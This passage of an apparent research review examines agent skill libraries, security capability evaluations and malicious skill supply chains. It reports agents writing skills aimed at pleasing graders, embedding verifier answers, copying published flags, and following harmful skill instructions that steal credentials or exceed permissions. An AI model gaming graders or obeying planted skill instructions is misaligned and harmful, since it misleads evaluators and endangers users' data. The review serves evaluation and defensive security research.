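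The library did help on tasks where the answer had to match exactly. Agents with a library scored higher in five of six comparisons on these tasks and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, agents without one scored higher in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills keep procedures and formats consistent but can make an agent rely too heavily on earlier solutions.

GPT-4o, a much older model, accumulated 384 skills over the five streams, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. GPT-4o tended to save task-specific skills instead of merging related lessons.

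Some of what the agents learned was about the grader. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a finance skill that recommends matching the wording style the judge expects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a medical skill that advises covering several dimensions because the verifier may be a language model with a scoring guide. Like the grading rules in some SkillsBench skills, these lessons can raise a score without improving the work. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact answers rose from 0.321 to 0.857, whether or not it could write skills. A gain that large may come partly from learning the required answer format.

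### Why the results differ

The four benchmarks gave agents different feedback, tested them on different kinds of task and compared them with different baselines.

| Benchmark | Feedback before the final skill | Test tasks | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | None | The same task | No skills | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| SkillLearnBench | None, self-review, a teacher or automated checks | Variations of the same task | No skills | +17 to +21 points |
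| SkillEvolBench, skills written after attempts | Verifier results and a summary of the attempt | Harder related tasks | No skills | −2.6 to +0.4 points |
| ContinualSkillBench | A score and comments after each task | Later tasks in the stream | Earlier context and feedback | −0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Feedback alone can't explain why some self-written skills help and others don't. In SkillLearnBench, models wrote one-shot skills without any feedback, and those skills improved results by 20 points. SkillEvolBench supplied detailed test results as feedback and found almost no gain.

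The starting score probably matters more. SkillLearnBench excluded tasks that its agent could already solve more than half the time, so agents passed only about 10% without a skill. In SkillsBench, the three configurations started between 36% and 47%, so there were more tasks they had been passing that a skill could make them fail. Agents in SkillLearnBench also used most of the one-shot skills, whereas many agents in the SkillsBench audit never found theirs. A rough procedure seems more likely to help if the agent reads it and usually fails without it.

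The similarity between old and new tasks matters too. SkillLearnBench's tasks resemble those of an office that cleans the same questionnaire every year, where the data changes but the procedure doesn't. SkillEvolBench is the better guide if the office's agent must apply what it learned to another department's questionnaire, which has different codes, and also write a report.

The measured benefit of skills also depends on the baseline. In ContinualSkillBench, skills look useful compared with an agent that forgets everything, but not compared with one that remembers its previous work. However, remembering everything becomes impractical as the history grows, and a skill is easier to share or correct than the records of a hundred tasks. Guan and colleagues also tried searching the earlier records for relevant passages. In healthcare, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.617 with this method and 0.635 with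 skills, a small advantage for skills in a single test.

### When a wrong lesson stays in the library

A mistake usually affects only the task in which it occurs, but if the agent saves it as a skill, it can affect every later task that uses that skill. If each skill an agent writes has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a library of 40 skills has an 87% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

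Errors can also lead to new errors. If the survey agent stores the rule "blank out every 99", its cleaned files will never contain a respondent aged 99. The agent might later conclude that 99 is an impossible age and add a check that enforces the mistake.

An agent's own checks may miss errors in a skill it wrote, because the checks can rest on the same false assumptions. They can also be too weak. In SkillsBench, a generated skill for reading vital signs from radar data set such loose limits for plausible results that the script accepted its own implausible output. The curated skill also had a cross-check that the generated one lacked.

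A human reviewer can supply facts that the agent lacks, such as what 99 means in each column, and can recognise a skill that contains an answer. In the SkillsBench audit, self-generated skills had their strongest success on a task about stopping parts of a web page from shifting. Claude passed every attempt with its own skill and none with the curated one. But the generated skill named the faulty components and listed every label that the verifier checked, so it would have been little use on another website.

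As in ACES, skills that looked good didn't necessarily help. In SkillLearnBench, Skill Creator's skills had the highest average scores for coverage and for how clear and usable their instructions were, but they led to the lowest average pass rate of the four methods.

Held-out tasks, which the agent doesn't see while writing a skill, are a better test of that skill than the tasks the agent learned from. In SkillEvolBench, skills revised after failures raised the average pass rate on the original learning tasks by 4.0 points (calculated from the published results) but lowered it by 2.6 points on the harder new tasks.

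The research office could let its agent learn from two years of exports and keep a third year's export for testing. It would accept a revised skill only if the agent did better with it than with the previous version, which it would keep in case the new one failed later. The test export would need to include a 99-year-old for the test to detect the original mistake.

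## Evidence from cybersecurity and exploitation tasks

Security researchers often test agents with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover a hidden string called the flag. A script can check the flag instantly, so the challenges suit experiments that compare an agent with and without written guidance. One such experiment found no clear benefit from guidance, but its results do not rule out a large one.

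### Fifteen challenges and four amounts of guidance

*When Skills Don't Help* reanalyses an experiment that predates the SKILL.md format. An agent attempted each of 15 challenges three times under each of four conditions, making 180 runs in total. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same professional analysis tools, which the agent called through MCP. The conditions differed in how much guidance the agent had in its context.

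| Guidance | Tokens | Successful runs | Pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | 20.1 min |
| Lessons from earlier debugging sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% | 19.1 min |
| A general procedure with templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% | 18.5 min |
| All of the above, plus navigation files | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% | 17.1 min |

The researchers treat the four conditions as rough equivalents of no skill, self-generated skills, curated skills and a comprehensive library. The pass rate was 8.9 percentage points higher with the full guidance, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. The four pass rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), and a test for a steady upward trend was also inconclusive (p = 0.25). The pass rate rose and the average time fell with each increase in guidance, which could reflect a small real benefit or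 chance.

### What 45 runs can detect

If guidance really raises the pass rate from 77.8% to 86.7%, an experiment would need roughly 290 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 45 runs per condition, the chance is only about 20%. It would reach 80% only if the guided agent passed about 97% of the time.

Even this calculation is generous, because the 45 runs are three attempts at each of 15 challenges and so aren't fully independent.

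The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the effect is zero. But their summary states that "the marginal benefit of Skills collapses" in offensive security, which the data don't support because the interval includes the 16.6-point average gain in SkillsBench.

The gain also looks larger as a share of the room for improvement. Ten of the 45 runs failed without guidance and six failed with full guidance, so failures fell by 40%. The same measure, called normalized gain, averages 25.5% in SkillsBench. The security result is still not statistically significant, but a gain of 8.9 points from a high starting score isn't necessarily a weak effect.

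The researchers argue that working without guidance would be the rational choice even if the gain were real, because the full guidance uses about 61 times as many tokens. The ratio is so large mainly because working without guidance uses only 591 tokens. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier for the fifty-skill library, 36,000 tokens cost about 9 cents to send the first time and 0.7 cents with each later request, or about 44 cents over 50 requests. Someone who needs the challenge solved might willingly pay that for nine more successes per hundred attempts.

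### Can feedback replace guidance?

The researchers propose that skills help less when an environment gives more precise feedback, because the agent can then discover its own mistakes. They call feedback precise when the same action always produces the same result, the result arrives as structured data, and it arrives soon enough for the agent to change course.

They derive three predictions:

- Within one domain, replacing structured tool results with raw text should make skills more useful.
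- Within one environment, skills should help less on tasks with frequent, immediate checks than on tasks with rare or delayed ones.
- Guidance that contradicts the feedback should hurt, while guidance that the environment can't supply, such as local conventions, should help.

Replacing structured results with raw text would be the most informative test, because it changes the feedback but not the challenges. The prediction about contradictory guidance is less distinctive, since almost any theory of skills implies that wrong advice hurts and that supplying missing facts helps. The researchers are working on a larger experiment that varies both feedback and guidance.

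*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) disputes the premise, arguing that security environments deliberately obscure feedback, so a failed attempt may produce no explanation. Both descriptions can be true of the same challenge, because an analysis tool can report a program's exact state without indicating which approach to try next.

The high starting score explains the small gain at least as well. Only 22% of runs failed without guidance, so guidance could have added at most 22 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they would need harder challenges to separate this ceiling effect from the effect of feedback.

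The harness also loaded all the guidance at the start instead of letting the agent choose skills on demand, so the agent's context held thousands of tokens about other kinds of challenge. The three conditions with guidance included a program for classifying challenges, which the minimal condition lacked, so the text wasn't quite the only difference. The experiment used a single model, now more than a year old.

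### A lesson in the wrong place

On one challenge, the agent failed all three attempts without guidance, succeeded in two of three with only the templates, and succeeded in one of three with all the guidance. The run records suggest that a lesson from earlier work, which was in the full guidance but not in the templates, steered the agent toward an analysis method that doesn't suit that type of challenge.

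The original paper calls this "false lesson propagation". The example illustrates the danger well, but the numbers are tiny. The full guidance did worse than the templates by only one run and still did better than no guidance.

### The security tasks in SkillsBench

The gain that Li and colleagues report for the seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench is much larger, at 18.9 points (from 29.5% to 48.4%).

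Most of that gain comes from one defensive task, intrusion detection, which agents never passed without a skill and passed 81.5% of the time with one. The average pass rate for the other six tasks rises from about 34.4% to 42.9%, a gain of 8.5 points, which is almost the same as in the 180-run study. The close match is probably a coincidence, but the two studies clearly conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

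Another of the seven tasks is also defensive and involves Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. Skills lowered the pass rate on this task by 7.4 points. A defensive audit of software dependencies is among the ten tasks with the largest gains in the benchmark. The cybersecurity average is therefore weak evidence about exploitation, though it shows that a missing procedure can make a large difference on a particular security task.

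### Removing expert knowledge from an attack agent

An experimenter can also remove expert knowledge from an agent that already has it. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system in which several agents cooperate to find and exploit software flaws. The agents can look up documents based on two public catalogues of software weaknesses. They also share a long-term memory of patterns, strategies and actions from earlier tasks, and can run their attempts in an isolated environment and read the results.

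The system was tested on three benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting and exploiting real flaws, and CyberGym has a large set of tasks in which an agent must reproduce known flaws. The table shows success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the system | Cybench | BountyBench, exploitation | BountyBench, detection | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
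| Complete | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Without security documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Without running its attempts | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

Removing the documents lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.5 points, while removing the ability to run attempts lowered them by 12.5 to 47.5 points. The BountyBench scores change in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 tasks of each kind, so the 7.5-point loss from removing the documents would be three tasks.

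Feedback mattered far more than documents did, but this result doesn't test the feedback hypothesis, which predicts that documents would help more if the agent couldn't run its attempts. The published comparison removes only one component at a time, so it doesn't measure how much documents help without feedback.

The test also understates the value of expert knowledge. The researchers had filled the memory in advance with a small set of lessons from security databases and human experts, and these lessons remained when they removed the documents. The memory is closer to a skill library than the documents are, because it contains strategies and working steps rather than reference material. Removing the memory lowered performance by 5 to 20 points, though some of that drop came from losing what the system had learned during the test rather than the curated guidance.

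Knowledge bases can also make agents perform worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Six of the agents had knowledge bases, and three of those scored notably better without them. One rose from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. In the logs, agents often retrieved material that didn't match the target and then pursued the wrong explanation. The knowledge bases helped consistently only when they held verified material about a specific known flaw.

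Peng and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents with very short prompts and no specialised design. These agents scored 72 and 69, better than most of the purpose-built systems. Evaluations of security skills therefore need a strong general agent as a baseline, because almost any addition can look useful when the baseline agent is badly designed.

### Skills rewritten after every failure

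CyberEvolver lets an agent revise its own skills while it works on one target. Four parts of the agent can change: its general strategy, its rules for using the environment, the code that filters what it sees, and a library of skills in a format based on Anthropic's. After a failed attempt, a model diagnoses what went wrong and writes several revised versions of the agent. The most promising versions become the basis for the next round, with at most 16 attempts per target.

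Fan and colleagues compared the evolving agent with 16 independent attempts by the original agent, counting a target as solved if any attempt succeeded. They used four models and three benchmarks, one of them in two versions. The evolving agent solved more targets in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. After its first four attempts, the original agent gained only 1.4 points from the next twelve.

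The comparison shows that learning from failures works better than simply trying again. It is unclear how much the skill library contributed, because the other three parts changed along with it. The revisions also apply only to the target that prompted them. Skill libraries are normally meant for reuse, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether a skill from one target helps with another.

Their results with ACE, which builds a playbook from small edits, address that question more directly. In one test, ACE kept a single playbook for many targets. With four attempts per target, the original agent solved more targets than ACE in nine of the 16 comparisons, fewer in six and the same share in one. ACE averaged about two percentage points lower (calculated from the published results). A separate test with Kimi K2.5 gave each target its own playbook and allowed 16 attempts. ACE solved more targets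 than the original agent on two benchmarks (43.2% vs. 39.6% and 27.5% vs. 20.0%) but fewer on the third (54.5% vs. 60.6%).

These results are consistent with agents misapplying lessons. Security targets differ a great deal, so a lesson that helps with one can be irrelevant or misleading for the next. A good skill library could still help, since an agent can leave an unsuitable skill unopened.

### Investigating a break-in

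Defensive work can be quite different from a capture-the-flag challenge. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on incident response, which involves finding out what an intruder did and repairing the damage. Each of its ten cases provides a copy of the disk from a computer the researchers had attacked, along with alerts from a security product. The agent must report what happened and write a cleanup plan.

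Only 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions triggered alerts. The agents tended to follow those alerts without searching the rest of the disk, and their plans often fixed only the most obvious problem. All 23 models in the main test were better at detection than at planning. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning.

The researchers then wrote skills based on the experience of a professional incident-response team. The skills contain report templates and general routines for investigating and repairing a computer, but not the expected findings, file locations or flaws for the ten cases.

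Planning improved most, with GPT-5.4's score on one case rising from 26% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for the hidden mechanisms an intruder leaves behind to regain access rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for them rose from 49% to 75%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one case and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that it stopped after working through the categories in the skill, although both cases contained traces that didn't fit any of them.

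Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints. A human expert who marked a sample without seeing their scores agreed with them closely, so the grading seems sound. It is harder to tell whether the checkpoints favour the skill, because the same team produced both. A template that prompts the agent for each part of a repair plan will naturally score well on a checklist of what a complete plan contains. Completeness also matters in a real incident, so much of the gain is probably useful. The published examples are among the largest changes and don't represent the average.

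The result fits the feedback hypothesis, since the agent can't learn from a copied disk that its plan has left a back door open. But the agents with the largest gains also started with low planning scores, so the ceiling explanation predicts the same result.

### Better tools and better instructions

*CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies tools and guidance separately in a test on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and software flaws, much of it in public databases and company reports. An agent answered questions from four such databases and 321 report summaries. In the basic version, the agent searched plain files with ordinary commands. In the improved version, it had seven purpose-built tools that could, for instance, follow the official links between databases.

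GPT-5.4 answered 691 questions with and without the tools, and with and without skills for each type of question. The table shows the average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Without skills | With skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | 0.610 | 0.672 | +0.062 |
| Purpose-built tools | 0.746 | 0.829 | +0.083 |

The skills helped slightly more once the agent had the tools, which suggests that good tools don't replace written guidance. The skills include advice to follow an official link before trusting a similar-looking passage, and that advice is of little use if no tool can follow the link. On one linking task, the agent scored 0.317 with neither skills nor tools, 0.350 with skills alone, 0.600 with tools alone and 1.000 with both.

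Other tasks had different patterns. When the agent had to match a written description to database entries and no link recorded the answer, skills alone did about as well as skills and tools together. On questions that required combining several reports, neither skills nor tools made much difference. On one task, adding skills to the tools lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.723.

This counts against a general claim that good tools make guidance unnecessary, but it doesn't directly test the feedback hypothesis, because that hypothesis concerns feedback on the agent's actions and the tools gave the agent better access to information. The difference between the two gains is only 0.021, from one model, so it could easily be chance.

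### How an agent got the flag

Attack benchmarks usually count a challenge as solved when the agent submits the right flag. But an agent can sometimes find the flag in an exposed file, reproduce it from its training data, or look it up online, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is better at exploitation.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Its system, CTF-Abacus, labels each action, finds the first step that exploits the target, and checks whether the flag appeared only after that step. It confirmed exploitation for 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

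Requiring this evidence lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the order of the models. The correlation between the rankings with and without this requirement was 0.60 overall. On one benchmark it was slightly below zero, so the ordinary ranking there did not predict which models had most often demonstrated an exploit.

Models reached some of the unconfirmed flags legitimately, by reasoning without running any code, which can take real skill. Human reviewers checked 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from training. CTF-Abacus also relies on language models to identify the exploit. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine exploitation and 86.7% of its verdicts that the exploit was missing.

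*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested whether agents were recalling solutions by entering them in live competitions, whose challenges had no published solutions. Agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on a benchmark of challenges from past competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so the paper also reports two tests on the older benchmark.

In one test, giving an agent web search raised its success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, including 63 in which the agent copied a flag. In the other test, agents without web search were told to rely on their own reasoning and not on anything they had learned about the challenge. Their success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 to 35 successes out of 360.

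Lee and colleagues attribute much of that fall to the agents no longer recalling known solutions. This is plausible, but the instruction also barred the agents from using "any pre-trained knowledge", so they may have avoided ordinary security knowledge too. Chance could also explain a gap of only 14 successes. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are old, and newer ones are more likely to have published solutions in their training data.

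Shortcuts can make a skill look less or more effective than it is. If an agent already recovers a flag by a shortcut, a skill that teaches it the real method can't raise its score on that challenge. If a few of the 35 successes without guidance in the 180-run study came from shortcuts, they could have hidden a benefit. A skill written from public solutions, on the other hand, may raise the score by revealing the flag.

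### Are there tests on large exploit benchmarks?

Fifteen challenges are too few to settle the question, but much larger sets of exploitation tasks exist. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers published up to June 2026. Its list includes CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, and ExploitGym, with 898 tasks involving ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and operating-system kernels.

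No published experiment seems to compare agents with and without skills on ExploitGym. The closest results come from CyberGym, where removing Co-RedTeam's security documents lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 30.2%. That difference could be due to chance, even with one run on each of the 1,507 tasks. He, Fox and their colleagues also compared CyberGym success over time for a version with a fixed set of expert lessons and a version with no memory. The fixed lessons helped early on, but both versions soon stopped improving. This is perhaps the closest to a test of curated skills on a large exploit benchmark, although the lessons were part of a complex system and weren't in separate skill folders.

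A comparison on ExploitGym's 898 tasks would be far more precise than the 180-run study. If agents passed about 30% of tasks, one attempt at each task under each condition would give a confidence interval of about plus or minus four percentage points. The skill authors would have to write the skills without seeing the test tasks, and the experiment should include a placebo condition.

The grading would still matter because, as the survey points out, pass-or-fail scores can't distinguish real ability from a good fit to a particular benchmark, and capture-the-flag tests tend to overestimate what agents can do against real systems. Checking the records of successful runs, as CTF-Abacus does, would at least show whether a skill led to more genuine exploits.

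### What an unguided test can miss

Developers and governments run capability evaluations to learn what a model could do, often before deciding which safeguards it needs. In security, they usually want to know what a capable and determined person could achieve with the model. That person might give the model expert instructions, so a test without them can underestimate the risk.

The published results don't support adding a fixed correction, such as 8.9 or 18.9 points, to every unguided score, because the gain depends on the task, the model and the guidance. The underestimate could be largest where the unguided score is lowest. On the intrusion-detection task, the SkillsBench agents went from 0% to 81.5% with guidance, so a score of zero didn't mean they were far from being able to do it. It is unknown whether the same is true of exploitation tasks.

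Giving the agent more attempts is not a good substitute for letting it learn from its failures. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the original agent would have seemed close to its limit after four attempts, yet revised versions of it solved many more targets. An evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's ability should therefore include this kind of learning, as well as tests with expert guidance.

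Adding one large collection of security advice isn't enough either, since three of the six knowledge bases in Peng and colleagues' comparison made their agents worse. Evaluators could try several kinds of guidance on practice tasks, choose the most effective, and report results with and without it on held-out tasks. Failure with guidance is better evidence of a limit in the agent's ability than failure without it, though it could also mean the guidance was poor.

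Refusals need to be treated separately from failures. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, and the researchers averaged its results over the other nine. Counting the refusals as failures would have understated the model's ability, because they showed only that it would not do the work in that set-up.

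## Checking a skill before trusting it

Installing a stranger's skill carries risks like those of installing a program. The research office's survey skill, for example, includes a script, `check_responses.py`, that can normally open any file the person using the agent can open. The written instructions need the same caution, because the agent tends to follow them and may be able to send email, delete folders or run commands. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

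### Careless, malicious and changed skills

A skill can do harm through its author's carelessness or malice. For example, a survey skill that edits the original export could destroy the only copy of the responses, and a malicious skill could steal passwords. A skill that was safe when someone checked it can become harmful later if its author edits it or an intruder takes over the author's account.

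Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of about 30. The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a security scanner for skills, cites research on 42,447 marketplace skills that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% and likely malicious intent in 5.2%. *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Much of the gap probably exists because it is easier to find a suspicious pattern than to confirm malice.

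Malicious skills also tend to come in clusters. More than half of the 157 came from one group of publishers. Early in 2026, Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* reported an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw. The audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12%, and 335 of them seemed to belong to a single campaign. The risk of encountering a malicious skill therefore depends heavily on the registry and the date.

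### A clean skill that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents how, in July 2026, someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copies were identical to the genuine skills when they appeared on the skills.sh registry on 5 July. On 11 July the publisher added harmful instructions, and the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day. Agents that followed the instructions ran a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker.

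Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August. GitHub and Vercel, which runs the registry, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. This total adds up the installs of each skill, so a person who installed six skills counts at least six times. It also includes installs from before 11 July. The total doesn't measure how many agents followed the harmful instructions, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected.

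The same person also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed up for three weeks. Two packages are too few for a general comparison, but the difference suggests skill registries had weaker monitoring. Removal from the registry also didn't delete installed copies, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users had to remove those themselves.

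### How often agents go along

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents behave unsafely when a skill or the files around it contain harmful material. It has 155 cases based on 47 SkillsBench tasks, and the user's request is harmless in every case.

Each case has its own program that checks what the agent left behind for one specific unsafe result, such as leaked data in the finished file or a false entry in the agent's memory. Three human experts reviewed every case and its program. GPT-5.5 also classified 465 runs from their records, without seeing the programs' verdicts, and matched about 93% to 94% of those verdicts.

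| Harness | Model | Cases with the unsafe result | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM 5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code | GLM 5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex | MiniMax M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
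| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |

The harness made a large difference for GLM 5.1 and almost none for MiniMax M2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the safest, but Jin and colleagues tested it only in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of that safety came from the model and how much from the harness.

The cases fall into six risk domains. On average, agents were most vulnerable to misleading material they trusted (58.7%) and to being led to exceed their permissions (49.3%). The rates were 46.6% for lasting changes to memory or records and 41.6% for corrupted or leaked output. They were much lower for poisoned reference material and software dependencies (20.1%) and for tampering with the programs agents run (19.2%). Jin and colleagues think agents are more cautious about changes to running software than about misleading text. However, in at least one tampering case, the provider's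 safety filter stopped GPT-5.5 before it could finish, and the benchmark counted this as no unsafe result.

A correct final result is poor evidence that a skill is safe. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed its task in 62 runs, and 15 of those runs also produced the unsafe result, compared with 9 of its 93 other runs.

Every case was built to cause harm, so these percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary skill is to cause it. They also have a margin of error of six to eight points, since most combinations ran each case once. When Jin and colleagues ran 60 cases three times with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the unsafe result occurred in 25, 25 and 29 cases. All the models are older than today's leading ones, whose rates may be quite different.

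### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's list covers skills from publication to use. The risks below follow Ankerholz's (2026) summary in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*. The defences come from OWASP's June draft, except the defence for the fifth risk, which OWASP added after the draft. That defence comes from Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Main defence |
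|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | A skill that looks legitimate does hidden harm | Signed skills and scans by the registry |
| Supply chain compromise | Attackers flood a registry or take over accounts | Public records of who published and changed what |
| Over-privileged skills | A skill has more access than its job needs | Minimal permissions |
| Insecure metadata | A skill uses a false brand name or understates its permissions | Automatic checks of names and declared permissions |
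| Untrusted external instructions | A skill sends the agent to a web page that can change | A fixed copy of the page |
| Weak isolation | A skill runs with all of the agent's access | A sandbox |
| Update drift | An installed skill no longer matches a version known to be good | Fixed versions |
| Poor scanning | Harmful skills pass automated checks | Scans that examine meaning and behaviour |
| No governance | Nobody knows which skills are installed or can withdraw them | An inventory and audit records |
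| Cross-platform reuse | Security settings disappear when a skill moves to another harness | A common format and a fresh check |

Ankerholz rates the first two risks critical, the next four high and the last four medium, as the June draft did. But Adversa AI, a security vendor whose researchers reviewed the list, says version 1.0, published on 17 August, deliberately omits severity scores until a separate scoring system is ready at the end of 2026. The ratings are therefore best treated as provisional.

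### Known sources and careful reading

The first thing to check is who published the skill. Looking up the genuine project's address would have exposed the false Paperclip skills. OWASP also recommends cryptographic signatures, which show that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since signing. A signature doesn't show that the skill is any good, and it doesn't help if an intruder has stolen the key. Popularity is a poor substitute for a known source. At the peak of the ClawHub campaign, five of the seven most-downloaded skills were malware.

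Reading a skill's files can reveal careless instructions, requests for unnecessary access, and steps unrelated to the stated purpose. This is often quick, since most skills are a single file of about two pages. The reviewer should also read any supporting files. In a 60-case test, Jin and colleagues removed the suspect supporting files but kept the skill's text, and the number of unsafe results fell from an average of 26 to 15, so some of the danger was evidently outside SKILL.md. The reviewer also needs to follow any web links, though the linked pages can change the next day. A person who can judge the survey instructions may not be able to judge the Python script.

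### Scanners and false alarms

A scanner can apply the same rules to thousands of skills. SkillSpector works in two stages. The first searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns, traces how data moves through the code, and looks up known vulnerabilities in the software the skill depends on. An optional second stage uses a language model to assess the findings in context and discard false alarms.

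SkillSpector then calculates a risk score out of 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3. A score of up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 "caution", and anything higher "do not install". Two high findings score 50 and get a "caution", but in a skill with scripts they score 65 and get a "do not install". Six medium findings without scripts score 60 and also get a "do not install", so a long skill can fail on many less serious findings.

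Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran only the first stage on six skills from his own company and 47 that came with the company's everyday tools. SkillSpector rated 15 "safe", 23 "caution" and 15 "do not install". Almost all of the last group were official plugins from the tools' vendors. One high-severity warning concerned a passage on how the agent should protect itself from hostile text. Another concerned test scripts that read settings and started other programs, as test scripts normally do.

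Most of these warnings were probably false alarms, though official skills can be carelessly written too, and Churchill describes only two findings in detail. The second stage might have removed many of the false alarms. NVIDIA says this stage raises precision, the share of warnings that are correct, to about 87%. The trial included no known malicious skills, so it doesn't show how many SkillSpector would catch.

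False alarms are a problem for any scanner when malicious skills are rare. Adversa AI reports that the scanners it tested flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. At the 0.16% rate above, 16 of 10,000 skills would be malicious. A scanner that caught all 16 and flagged 9% of the rest would produce about 915 warnings, fewer than 2% of them about malicious skills. Some of the other warnings would still be useful because they would identify carelessly written skills, but someone would have to read them all. Scanners also miss harmful skills, so a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

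Churchill and Adversa AI both advise against letting a scanner block skills automatically. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends blocking a skill's release after a critical or high finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts the risk. A company could reasonably apply NVIDIA's rule to skills it writes itself, provided a person can overrule the scanner quickly. Applying the rule to every installation without that option would have blocked most of Churchill's 15 plugins. A scan also doesn't measure whether a skill improves the work, so a skill that passes still needs a paired test.

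### Fixed versions

An office can protect itself from later changes to a skill by keeping the exact version it reviewed. It records a hash, which is a short code calculated from the skill's files that changes if the files are altered. Before the skill runs, the harness or another program checks that the files still match the hash. An office that had reviewed the false Paperclip skills on 5 July and kept that version would not have received the harmful instructions added on 11 July, but keeping the 12 July version would have preserved those instructions.

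Keeping a skill at a fixed version also blocks improvements until someone reviews them. The office might keep using a script with a known security flaw, or an old code for "refused to answer". And the hash covers only the skill's own files, not any web page they link to.

### Restricted tools and sandboxes

A skill for cleaning survey data doesn't need to send email or read the payroll folder. If the harness denies those actions, neither a careless nor a malicious skill can make the agent perform them. The restriction must be set in the harness, because the `allowed-tools` field in a skill only lists tools the agent may use without asking. The main weakness of restrictions is that they don't prevent harm done with permitted tools. For example, an agent that may edit the survey file can also delete valid answers from it.

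Jin and colleagues tested a set of restrictions in Claude Code with GLM 5.1, including denied commands and scans for passwords and hostile text. The restrictions blocked eight actions across six cases, but four of those cases still ended in the unsafe result. Unsafe results barely changed overall, from 19 to 20 of 60. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 in Codex was given written safety advice. Unsafe results fell from 25 to 18 of 60, but completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. With so few cases, both drops could be due to chance.

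A sandbox is an isolated environment that gives a skill only the files and network access it needs for a job. It limits the damage from a harmful skill even if nobody has recognised the harm, since the skill can't steal passwords that aren't in the sandbox. But the data for the job, such as survey responses, has to be there, so a harmful skill can still corrupt it, or leak it if the network is open.

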